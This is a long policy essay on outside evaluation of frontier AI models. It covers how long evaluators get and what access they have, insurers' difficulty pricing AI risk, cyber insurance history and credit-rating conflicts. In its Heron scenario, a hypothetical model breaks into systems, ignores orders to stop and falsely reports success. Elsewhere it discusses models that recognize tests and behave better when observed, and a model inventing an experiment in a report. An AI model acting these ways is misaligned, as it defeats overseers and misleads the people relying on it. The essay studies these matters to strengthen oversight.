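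Evaluators can make their tests harder to recognize. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that measures how easily models recognize a given test. It works with any test built for the British institute's Inspect software, and two of the authors work at the institute. A more direct solution is to study records of real work, where there is no test to recognize, but only the developer and its customers have those records.

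### The access evaluators have had

Underwriters usually rely on questionnaires, documents and tests of the finished product. AIUC's testers, for example, examine a customer's agent as the customer has set it up, with its safeguards on. The frontier model inside that agent belongs to another company, which has no contract with the insurer and no duty to answer its questions.

METR, Apollo and the government institutes test the frontier models themselves, usually before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the published figures on how long these evaluators get for testing. An AI model did much of the research, which miclchen spot-checked. The list may not be typical because it omits the many cases in which nobody disclosed a duration. The table combines these figures with the terms that evaluators and developers have published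 elsewhere.

| Evaluator | Time allowed | Safeguards | Information from inside | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters' testers (AIUC) | Four to eight weeks for a certificate | On | The customer's documents and controls, but usually nothing on the frontier model's internals | A certificate |
| METR | GPT-4.5: 7 days. GPT-5: three weeks. Mythos 5.1: 10 business days | GPT-5.6 Sol: versions with and without | The model's reasoning, answers to questionnaires, some test results and an interview | The developer reviews the text first |
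| Apollo Research | Claude Sonnet 4.5: less than a week | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Findings have appeared in developers' system cards |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: less than a week. Opus 4.5: 8 days. Opus 4.6: three working days | Some off in some tests | Accounts differ | Publishes some findings and keeps others private |
| CAISI (US), since renamed CAISSI | Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6: one week each | Often reduced or removed | Mostly undisclosed | Early agreements did not provide for it |

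The two government institutes did not get noticeably more time than the private groups. All of them got less than the minimum of 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models recommends for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR had half that for Mythos 5.1, and the British institute had less than a sixth of it for Opus 4.6.

An outside evaluation can depend heavily on what the developer tells the evaluator. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR also used a source it was not free to disclose, so readers cannot judge the value of that source.

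Publication terms matter just as much. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on private information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight." For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off.

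Such disclosures follow a recommendation by Casper and colleagues that auditors state what access they had, so that readers can interpret the result. Suppose two evaluators each report finding no serious problems. If one had three days and a chat window, and the other had a month and the company's logs, the second report is far stronger evidence.

Private evaluators have sometimes had much deeper access. METR's summary of its Mythos 5.2 evaluation refers readers to a separate assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR published that assessment four days earlier and had much more internal information for it. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had three weeks of deep access to test how OpenAI monitors its own agents.

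A private evaluator can examine a developer at least as thoroughly as the British and American institutes are publicly known to have done. The institutes may have access that they keep secret, and they can use classified knowledge when testing a model's weapons skills. But nonprofits that developers chose to let in have done the most thorough publicly known outside work on how models behave inside the companies that built them.

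### Restricted models and insurers

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a small group of approved partners, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, examined what this meant for its clients in a report that June. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re counts restricted-distribution models as a fourth category of frontier model, alongside open-source, open-weight and fully proprietary ones. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," he says in the Insurance Business article *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

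He worries that insurers would charge extra for what they don't know. If an insurer is confident that a product will cause $2 million of losses a year, it can charge slightly more than that. If it knows only that the figure is between $1 million and $6 million, it may charge $5 million to be safe. A careful customer then pays for the insurer's ignorance and may decide to go without cover.

Gallagher Re also argues that standard benchmarks would not give insurers what they need even if they could run them on every model. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) describes five gaps:

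- Benchmarks measure performance, while lawsuits arise from behavior. A model with an excellent score can still invent facts or misread instructions.
- Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.
- Narrow tests encourage developers to build models that behave alike, so an insurer's customers may all depend on systems with the same weaknesses.
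- The tests do not show whether one failure could hit many customers at once.
- Real users can type in practically anything, and no fixed set of safeguards covers every case.

Some popular benchmarks have also become so easy that they no longer separate good models from mediocre ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test. An underwriter learns little from the difference between 97% and 98%, and neither figure predicts how much a customer will lose if the model deletes a database. According to Global Reinsurance, Gallagher Re would rather have evaluators measure how often a model makes things up, how consistently it decides similar cases and how it fails. It also wants them to repeat the tests as developers update their models.

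The AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published the results within a week of the model's announcement, so the claim that outsiders could not test it is too strong. A magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, drew on those results in discussing the model. Reinsurance News reports that Gallagher Re knew about the institute's work but maintained that insurers needed wider independent access. That is fair, because the institute tested how well Mythos could attack a network, and an underwriter also has to know how often a business that uses the model will have an accident.

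Anthropic has since loosened the restriction. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for Mythos.

Public access of this kind is more useful to some insurers than to others. When Fable 5.1's filters flagged a request about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead, so Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was about as good at cyberattacks as Opus 4.8. An underwriter who covers a law firm that uses Fable can learn a lot from testing it, because the firm uses the same product with the same filters. But an underwriter who insures companies against cyberattacks would learn almost nothing from those tests about the danger from hackers who have an unfiltered model as strong as Fable.

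### What voluntary access depends on

Voluntary access depends on whether the developer invites an evaluator, on the contract, and on whether employees are willing to explain what the records mean. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned the last of these.

On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. It later named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told the newspaper that an investigation found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was or who had received it.

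The three researchers dispute this account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

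OpenAI rejects that. It said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A developer has good reason to control what its staff tell evaluators, and it may stop inviting evaluators if staff ignore the agreed limits. But an evaluator learns much of what it needs from conversations, and employees who fear for their jobs will answer only questions a lawyer has approved. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

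On September 9, before the dismissals, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI citing new reporting and research suggesting that the company may have limited the same independent investigation by METR and Redwood. The letter also raised the possibility that the incident was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs of several incidents. OpenAI replied on August 31 by referring him to sources that included METR's and Redwood's assessments. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office called the reply insufficient because it did not include the logs. OpenAI had given the outside evaluators information that it did not give a member of Congress, and could then cite their findings instead of providing the records.

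A legal right to access would settle some of these disputes. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed certifiers this right, and the EU's AI Office already has it. An evaluator with this right may still depend on an employee to point out which records are worth reading among a very large number.

### Who could have caught Heron

Heron's developer wants to know that the model is safe to sell, and invites each kind of evaluator to examine it. In 2% of its three-day jobs, Heron breaks into a system, ignores an order to stop and then reports that the job went well.

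If nobody at a company has noticed a problem with its model, the company can answer an underwriter's questionnaire honestly without revealing it. Hour-long tests of the finished product will also miss the problem if it takes longer than that to appear. The insurer may find out only when a customer files a claim.

An evaluator with METR's terms for Mythos 5.1 would do better. In ten business days it could run 149 three-day jobs at once, for a 95% chance of at least one bad run, and still have a week to study the results. Heron's final reports would show nothing wrong, but the evaluator could use software to search the model's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, as METR did with GPT-5. If it had only three working days, as the British institute had for Opus 4.6, its access would end just as the jobs finished.

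These odds assume that Heron does not recognize the test. If it recognized four jobs in ten and behaved perfectly in those, the evaluator would need 249 jobs for the same 95% chance. If Heron recognized every job as a test, no number of jobs would be enough.

Switching off the safeguards would show how good Heron is at breaking into systems, but its bad runs happen with the safeguards on. Access to its internals would be more useful once the evaluator had found a bad run, since the readouts would not identify which of thousands of runs to examine. The readouts might show whether Heron's false report was an invention, like the imaginary experiment in Mythos 5.1's coding session, or an honest mistake.

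The cheapest way to detect Heron's bad behavior is to read the engineers' logs, which already contain several bad runs from real work. The evaluator would not have to pay for hundreds of long jobs or worry that the model had detected a test. Any competent evaluator could do this, including an insurer that made access to the logs a condition of cover. METR and the British institute could ask for the logs, but the developer could refuse. The EU's AI Office could require the developer to provide them, but it would first have to suspect that they contained useful evidence.

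## Does bearing losses make an evaluator look harder? The record of cyber insurance

An insurer could require access to a developer's logs as a condition of cover, but it would then have to pay someone to read them. Supporters of insurance expect insurers to do so because they pay the claims. The closest test of that expectation is cyber insurance, which covers a company's costs after a hack or a leak of personal data. Cyber underwriters have much the same problem as an AI insurer would, because the risk comes from complicated software that the customer knows far better than they do, and that risk changes every year.

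### From inspections to questionnaires, and partway back

In 1997, AIG sold what most observers consider the first cyber policy, according to *Enhancing Cyber Resilience through Insurance* (Mauro and Grossman, 2025), a report funded by the cyber insurer Coalition. The policy paid up to $250,000 in legal costs for a premium of $2,500 a year, or $1,875 if a security association had audited and certified the customer's website. Early insurers had almost no data on losses, so they spent a lot of time inspecting applicants' systems. One firm, J.S. Wurzler, had assessed 400 small and midsize businesses by 2001. Based on its findings, it charged customers 5 to 15% more if they used Microsoft's Windows NT.

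The cyber insurance market grew after California passed a law in 2002 that required companies to tell residents when their personal data had leaked. By 2007, 33 states had followed. People who would never have known about a leak could now sue over it, and companies bought insurance to pay for the lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study that put the average breached company's legal costs at $1.07 million, more than six times what it spent on notifying people.

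Officials hoped insurance would also prevent breaches. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to help the market grow. Insurers were supposed to learn from claims which defenses worked and give discounts to customers that used them. Insurers could also revise their requirements at each yearly renewal, while Congress might take years to pass a law. Supporters of AI insurance now expect much the same from it.

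By then, though, insurers were examining their customers less. Dozens of insurers were competing for business, and claims were low. Mauro and Grossman report that US cyber insurers had an average loss ratio (the share of premiums paid out in claims) of 41% in 2015, compared with 69% for commercial property and casualty insurers. Trout puts the cyber figure for 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, at only 32.4%. An insurer with such profitable customers had little to gain from expensive inspections, and could lose those customers to a rival that didn't require inspections.

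Large companies could sometimes get cover after a phone call. In 2015 the head of a small business told a Senate subcommittee that her company had spent the past year adopting the government's main cybersecurity framework, but the renewal form had no place to say so. The company's premium rose 12% because its revenue had grown.

Ransomware changed this, because criminals who lock a company's data and demand payment can attack almost any business, including one that holds few customer records. By 2020 the average loss ratio had risen to 67%, and individual insurers' ratios ranged from 25% to 114%. Insurers raised premiums and added exclusions, and strong demand for cover allowed them to be stricter about security too. From early 2021 their questionnaires became longer and more technical, though a small business might still have to answer only four questions. Some large companies also had site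 visits, staff interviews and hardware inspections.

Trout attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on systems their companies were not ready to protect. The pandemic probably helped the attackers, but it cannot fully explain the losses, because Schwarcz and Wolff, as well as Mauro and Grossman, date the surge to 2019.

Trout reports that loss ratios and premiums later returned to about their pre-pandemic levels. More recently, insurers' total premiums fell by 7% while the number of policies hardly changed, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. FDD also finds that underwriting is more sophisticated than it was ten years ago but still relies mainly on what customers say about themselves.

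Cyber insurers bore losses throughout this history, but they examined customers closely only at the start, when they knew almost nothing, and again after 2019, when they had just lost money and customers had few alternatives. An insurer needs its claims to stay below its premiums, and examining customers is only one way to do that. It can also charge everyone more, lower its policy limits or exclude the worst risks. Trout makes a good case that cyber insurers have priced the market as a whole fairly well, but he notes that this is little evidence of whether they can price an individual customer's risk.

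### What drove the price

US insurers in the regulated part of the market must file their policies, application questionnaires and pricing formulas with state regulators. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, collected 235 of these filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. They read the filings and sorted the contents into categories, adding one whenever something new came up. Many filings were incomplete, so they had 34 different questionnaires and 69 pricing formulas.

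The typical questionnaire had 26 questions, and the longest had almost 70. Insurers focused on what data a company held, such as card numbers or medical records. They asked little about its computer systems, and only one asked how much it spent on security. Many asked whether the company had a security policy, but they rarely asked what the policy said.

The pricing formulas varied more:

| How the insurer set the premium | Number of formulas |
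|---|---|
| One price for every customer | 15 |
| One price for each broad hazard group | 4 |
| A base price, adjusted for factors such as industry and claims history | 11 |
| The same, but also adjusted for answers about security | 39 |

Insurers also had to justify their prices to the regulators, and 56 filings included an explanation. Many insurers admitted that they had no reliable data on losses. In a slide presentation of the research, Romanosky and colleagues paraphrased one insurer's method as "We're using someone else's guess." Some insurers copied their competitors' prices, and one used ten years of trends from insurance for people who manage other people's money.

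The slides also show how much a customer's answers could change the premium. Suppose a health care company with $80 million in assets wants a policy limit of $10 million. The insurer multiplies the base price of $5,000 by 4.786 for the higher limit and by 1.2 for the industry, which gives about $28,700. It then asks whether the company has a security policy and whether the company reviews it every year. The insurer can multiply the price by as little as 0.8 if both answers are yes, and by as much as 1.2 if both are no. Leaving aside the formula's other factors, the premium could be anywhere from about $23,000 to $34,500 depending on these two answers, and the insurer might never check them.

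The filings only partly support Schwarcz and Wolff's view that most cyber insurers set prices by size and industry, since 39 of the 69 formulas took security into account. (Mauro and Grossman give a lower share, 35% of 96 formulas, and the team's earlier slides also count 96.) But when a discount depends on answering yes to a security question, a company can get it without being secure. The sample also leaves out most of the less regulated market, where insurers do not have to file their formulas and a good deal of cyber insurance may be sold. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) describes traditional underwriting as still relying on industry, size, revenue and security surveys, and warns that the surveys may not be precise or reliable enough.

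### A false answer about multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the user's phone, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), Travelers alleged that ICS stated in its application that it required MFA for email, remote access to its network, and access to its servers and other equipment. The chief executive and a person responsible for network security signed the application.

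In May 2022 ransomware hit ICS's servers. Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had used MFA only on its firewall, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy, saying it would never have sold the policy if it had known. In August the two companies agreed to treat the policy as void from the beginning, so Travelers would pay nothing for the attack or any other claim, Insurance Journal reported. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the allegation was true.

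A technician with access to ICS's servers could probably have checked the answer in a few hours. Travelers seems to have learned it was false only after the attack, and the mistake cost it little. If an insurer can cancel a policy because of a false answer, the customer bears the loss that a better examination would have prevented, so the insurer has less reason to examine its customers.

Before the ICS case, the insurer Columbia also sued to avoid paying a customer, Cottage Health, after a data breach. Cottage Health, a health care provider, had paid $4.125 million to settle a class action. Inside Privacy's *Cyber Insurer Seeks to Void Data Breach Coverage Because of Purported Misstatements* explains that Columbia relied partly on alleged misstatements in a security self-assessment and partly on an exclusion for failing to maintain the safeguards described in the application.

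An insurer spends much less if it checks a customer's security only after a claim than if it checks every applicant. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models this choice for an insurer that gives discounts for security measures. In its data on more than 12,000 incidents, an information company has about a 1.5% chance of a data breach each year, and the median loss is $170,000. If an audit costs $40,000, auditing every customer would cost $40,000 per customer, while auditing only those that suffer a breach would cost an average of $600 per customer per year.

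Audits after a breach may discourage lying, but they find weaknesses only after criminals have used them. They also don't deter honest mistakes like that of Heron's developer, which doesn't know about the bad runs in its own logs.

### What insurers fail to learn from claims

The hopes of 2012 depended on insurers learning from incidents, but lawyers often prevent this. After an attack, the victim's lawyer usually hires the technical investigators to try to make their report privileged, which would stop people who sue the company from demanding to see it. Showing the report to an insurer could forfeit that protection. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers keep incident reports from insurers for this reason.

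The insurer may not want the report either. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that plaintiffs who get hold of it could build a stronger case against the customer. The insurer would then have to pay for it. If Heron damaged a hospital's records, a detailed report might show that the developer's logs had contained warnings for months. The report would help the insurer prevent the next accident but could make this one more expensive. Bearing losses can therefore give an insurer a reason not to investigate.

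Underwriters and others interviewed for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) said that insurers gathered very little data, and sometimes none, between selling a policy and renewing it, typically 12 months later. The paper also warns that a security measure can be in place but not work.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI insurers could avoid this problem by requiring a structured technical report before major claims are settled, and by sharing incident data across the industry. It also calls for a law requiring disclosure of severe AI incidents. Trout works for AIUC, and his coauthors include people at several insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Insurers probably couldn't enforce the reporting condition unless customers could share reports without plaintiffs obtaining them. A disclosure law would avoid that difficulty, but then the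 government, rather than insurers, would be compelling developers to disclose.

### Have insurers made companies safer?

Some cyber insurers send out forms and also scan the parts of a customer's network that are visible from the internet for problems such as outdated software. Coalition says in *Cyber insurance and Data* that it runs its own large data collection system and used the results to build the pricing plan it filed in Florida. Mauro and Grossman add that an insurer that receives data continuously can warn a customer when something changes, perhaps in time to stop an attack.

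Scans can mislead, though. Some companies set up a deliberately weak system as a decoy for attackers, and a scan may count it as a real weakness. A scan can also miss a supplier's poor security. And because scans are run from outside the network, they may not show whether a company uses MFA on its internal servers, which Travelers alleged ICS did not do.

The spread of multi-factor authentication is the most commonly cited example of insurers' influence. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers in the 2010s with making it an industry mainstay. That date looks too early, because Romanosky and colleagues found that questionnaires filed up to 2017 asked about two-factor authentication less often than about other technical measures, such as firewalls and encryption. By the 2020s, insurers did make it a condition of cover, as Trout notes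 in his reply to Schwarcz and Wolff. He argues that an insurer can require a precaution even if it doesn't know how much the precaution should lower the premium.

A company that adopted MFA only to get insurance is safer because of its insurer. It is harder to say how many companies did so, because ransomware was widely feared at the time, and governments and software companies were promoting MFA too. A convincing study would compare companies whose insurers had started to require MFA with similar companies whose insurers had not.

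Insurers can also compare customers' security measures with their later claims, and few others have the data to do this. Mauro and Grossman cite work by Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker, on using data to prioritize security investments. Such comparisons are useful but can exaggerate how much a measure helps.

Suppose well-run companies have a 1% chance of a claim each year and badly run ones a 3% chance, and MFA makes no difference to either. If 80% of the companies with MFA are well run, but 20% of those without it are, the first group will have a claim rate of 1.4% and the second 2.6%. MFA will therefore appear to cut claims almost in half. The insurer is still right to charge companies with MFA less, because on average they are less likely to make a claim. But requiring every customer to adopt MFA would not reduce claims.

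Comparisons between insurers raise a similar doubt. Loss ratios differed widely in 2020, and the insurers with the lowest may have required better security, or they may have chosen safer customers or charged more, neither of which makes anyone safer.

Allen credits insurers with much more than MFA, writing that underwriters' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice while Congress debated. Allen also writes that the market matured without developing a way to verify what customers told insurers. Both could be true, since a questionnaire can spread a habit even if nobody checks the answers. FDD reports that heads of security said underwriters' questions gave them leverage with their boards, but it found that underwriting had changed companies' security less than policymakers expected.

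### When a technical test pays for itself

Cyber insurers may have skipped testing because most of their customers were too small to justify the cost. Suppose a thorough technical test costs $40,000, and an insurer expects to pay out half of each premium in claims. A customer that pays $50,000 a year has expected claims of $25,000, so the test would cost more than it saved that year even if it prevented every claim. Turning away a few very risky applicants might save the insurer money, but it would have to test all the others to find them.

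If the customer pays $20 million a year, expected claims are $10 million, and the same test pays for itself if it reduces them by 0.4%. In general, a test is worth its cost when

share of claims prevented × expected claims > cost of the test.

Romanosky and colleagues put typical cyber premiums at $10,000 to $25,000 a year, so insurers could not have justified even a $40,000 test for most customers. Their failure to examine those customers is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a frontier developer.

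A premium of $20 million is plausible for such a customer. Allen cites a report that OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. At a hypothetical rate of 7 cents per dollar, $300 million of cover would cost $21 million a year. An insurer with that income could afford a serious examination. If running 149 three-day jobs with Heron and checking the results cost $2 million, and expected claims were $10 million, the work would pay for itself by reducing those claims by a fifth.

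But several insurers usually share a large policy. If ten insurers split the $20 million equally, each has expected claims of $1 million, and none would pay $2 million for a test on its own. They would have to divide the cost or let one insurer test on behalf of all. A single insurer or a mutual, which Trout prefers for other reasons, would not have this problem.

Cyber insurers let some large companies buy cover after a phone call, even though those companies paid enough for the insurers to afford a proper examination. Insurers skipped it because claims were low and a competitor would have taken the customer. An AI insurer could make the same choice after a few years of low claims.

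Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent for a market with a few large customers. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, inspects the reactors it covers and can charge a site more if it does badly. Trout reports that its ratings agree reasonably well with those of the federal regulator. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A later review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. These insurers had little data on losses, so they could not have relied on past claims alone. But they had help from a federal regulator with its own inspectors, and their customers' reactors changed little from year to year.

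### Scarce data and changing models

Having only a few customers makes testing affordable, but it leaves an insurer with few losses to learn from. A cyber insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1.5% annual chance of a breach, can expect about 150 breaches a year. An insurer of five AI developers, each with a 10% annual chance of a serious accident, would see one every two years on average. It could take decades to find out whether a precaution works, and by then the precaution would be obsolete.

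AI losses also vary widely in size. Allen's examples run from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's false answer cost Air Canada to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. Good data on losses can take a long time to arrive. Cyber insurance was more than 25 years old when US regulators redesigned insurers' yearly reports, which made state-level figures available, according to NAIC's *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025).

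Trout, Koyejo and colleagues write that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, and an insurer that examined a developer only at the start would be covering a very different product by the end. Cyber insurers have a harder job in one respect, because they face criminals who change tactics to get around new defenses, while many AI accidents involve no attacker. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that accidents should be easier to predict in principle, but they expect rapid changes in AI to cancel that advantage except in narrow, established uses.

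Trout, Koyejo and colleagues propose relying on tests instead of past claims. They compare these tests to penetration tests, in which a company pays experts to try to break into its systems. A good test of the current model may well be more informative than five years of claims against its predecessors. However, a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, whereas a firewall doesn't work better because it has detected a penetration tester. An insurer that set its prices by test scores could therefore give a discount to the model best at recognizing tests.

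So far, few insurers seem to examine their customers' AI closely. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a survey of businesses, only one in five said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys used different standards, which may explain some of the gap. But another survey of the Lloyd's market, which Allen quotes, found that insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI.

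Insurers that don't want to cover damage caused by AI can usually exclude it. Allen cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. An insurer that excludes this damage won't lose money on it, so it has no financial reason to find out how a customer's AI behaves.

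## What happens when the examined party pays: credit ratings and auditors

A certifier vouches for a model, unlike an insurer that excludes AI damage. Under most current proposals, the developer would choose and pay the certifier. Companies that sell bonds have chosen and paid their credit rating agencies this way for about fifty years. Economists have studied the results, and a regulator in one Indian state let them test an alternative on pollution auditors.

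### How issuers came to pay for ratings

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The issuer, usually a company or a government, promises to pay interest and repay the loan. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely the issuer is to keep that promise. On the scale used by S&P, one of the three main rating agencies, the safest bonds are AAA, followed by AA, A and BBB. Anything lower counts as speculative.

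John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909 and sold his ratings to investors in a book. His company, Moody's, started charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. Economists have offered several explanations for the switch. One is that photocopiers had made it easy to share a rating book without paying for it. Another is that the Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 had frightened investors, so issuers were willing to pay for ratings that would reassure them.

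Issuers also needed ratings because of regulation. In 1936 US officials barred banks from buying bonds that the rating books classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, began basing brokers' capital requirements partly on ratings from a few agencies it recognized. An issuer whose bond was rated below the required level lost many potential buyers, even if those buyers thought the rating was wrong. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) point out in *The Value of Ratings* that under such rules ratings could have large effects even if they contained no information about risk. They argue that researchers have to study the years before the rules existed to find out whether ratings inform anyone.

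An AI certificate could become valuable in the same way. If the law required developers to have one, or protected those that had one from lawsuits, developers would pay for one even if everyone knew the tests behind it were weak.

### Triple-A mortgages

In the years before 2008, banks bought thousands of home loans at a time, pooled them and sold slices of the pool to investors. The bottom slice took the first losses. If a pool held $100 million of loans and the top slice was $80 million, investors in the top slice lost nothing until the pool's losses passed $20 million. Top slices sold for more, so a bank earned more if the rating agency rated a larger share of the pool triple-A. Banks then pooled the lower slices from many deals and divided them into new slices. The result was a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO.

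The three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complicated products like these, according to figures from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

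The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its triple-A rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Only six private companies in the United States had that rating in early 2010. In 2006 Moody's gave the rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and later downgraded 83% of that year's triple-A mortgage securities.

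The Commission called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" and concluded that the crisis could not have happened without them. It listed pressure from the financial firms that paid for the ratings as one of several causes at Moody's, along with flawed computer models, the pursuit of market share, too few staff despite record profits, and weak public oversight. Insurance Journal reported in 2011 that Senate investigators had released internal documents showing that Moody's and S&P failed to heed their own warnings about the mortgage market.

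The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model, concluding that it gives markets a stronger and less biased signal than ratings that investors or governments pay for, despite the potential conflicts of interest. It points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. An agency that charges issuers can also publish its ratings for free, while one that relies on subscriptions has to withhold them from non-subscribers.

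The defaults show that the agencies ranked the securities correctly, but investors also needed to know how safe the safest ones were. Suppose an agency expects one in 1,000 of its triple-A securities and one in 50 of its BBB securities to default, but the true figures are one in five and four in five. The ranking is correct, but a pension fund that bought only triple-A securities is still in serious trouble. Similarly, an AI certifier could rank three models correctly and still be wrong to pass any of them.

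The agencies had been charging issuers for three decades before this happened, so payment alone cannot explain the timing. One likely reason is that the customers changed. Thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, and an agency can annoy any one of them without losing much business. Far fewer investment banks put together the mortgage deals, and each was a repeat customer. Frontier AI looks more like the mortgage market. A certifier with three large developers as clients would lose about a third of its income if one of them left.

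### What changes when the payer changes

S&P began charging issuers later than Moody's did, which allowed economists to separate the effect of payment from other changes in the bond market. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout this period, so its ratings served as a benchmark. Before S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings were lower than Moody's. They then rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the economy can't easily explain this, because it should have affected both agencies' ratings.

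The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. It lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Jiang and colleagues found higher S&P ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or had lower credit quality.

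That pattern is the best evidence that the fees were responsible. Without it, one could argue that issuers who paid S&P also gave it more information, and that this information was reassuring. The comparison does not show whether S&P became less accurate, since it might have been too strict before 1974. The effect was also modest, and the evidence comes from one agency's switch half a century ago, in a market for much simpler products. A later study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia supports the same conclusion. It compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors, and found a wider gap where the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake.

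In a 2011 paper, John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams at one credit rating agency. One rated new CDOs and dealt with the business side, and the other, the surveillance team, monitored the ratings afterward. The surveillance team was more accurate, and the size of the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently employed people who could judge these products better than its published ratings suggested.

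Griffin and Tang's 2012 paper, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, covers 916 CDOs. The agency used a computer model to calculate how much of each pool could be rated triple-A, but its staff could override the result. If the model's figure was $70 million out of $100 million, they might approve $80 million. Griffin and Tang found that these adjustments were often upward and tended to be largest for deals with the smallest triple-A shares under the model. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. When Griffin and Tang also accounted for the agency's departures from its own default standards, they found that the average triple-A slice had only about as much protection as those standards required for BBB.

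Griffin and Tang found that the obvious explanations did not account for most of the pattern. Rating properly involves judgment, though, and some adjustments may have reflected facts that the model left out. The bigger limitation is that issuers paid for all of these ratings, so the CDO study has no comparison group. It shows how an agency can loosen a standard while keeping its official model, but not how much of the loosening was due to payment.

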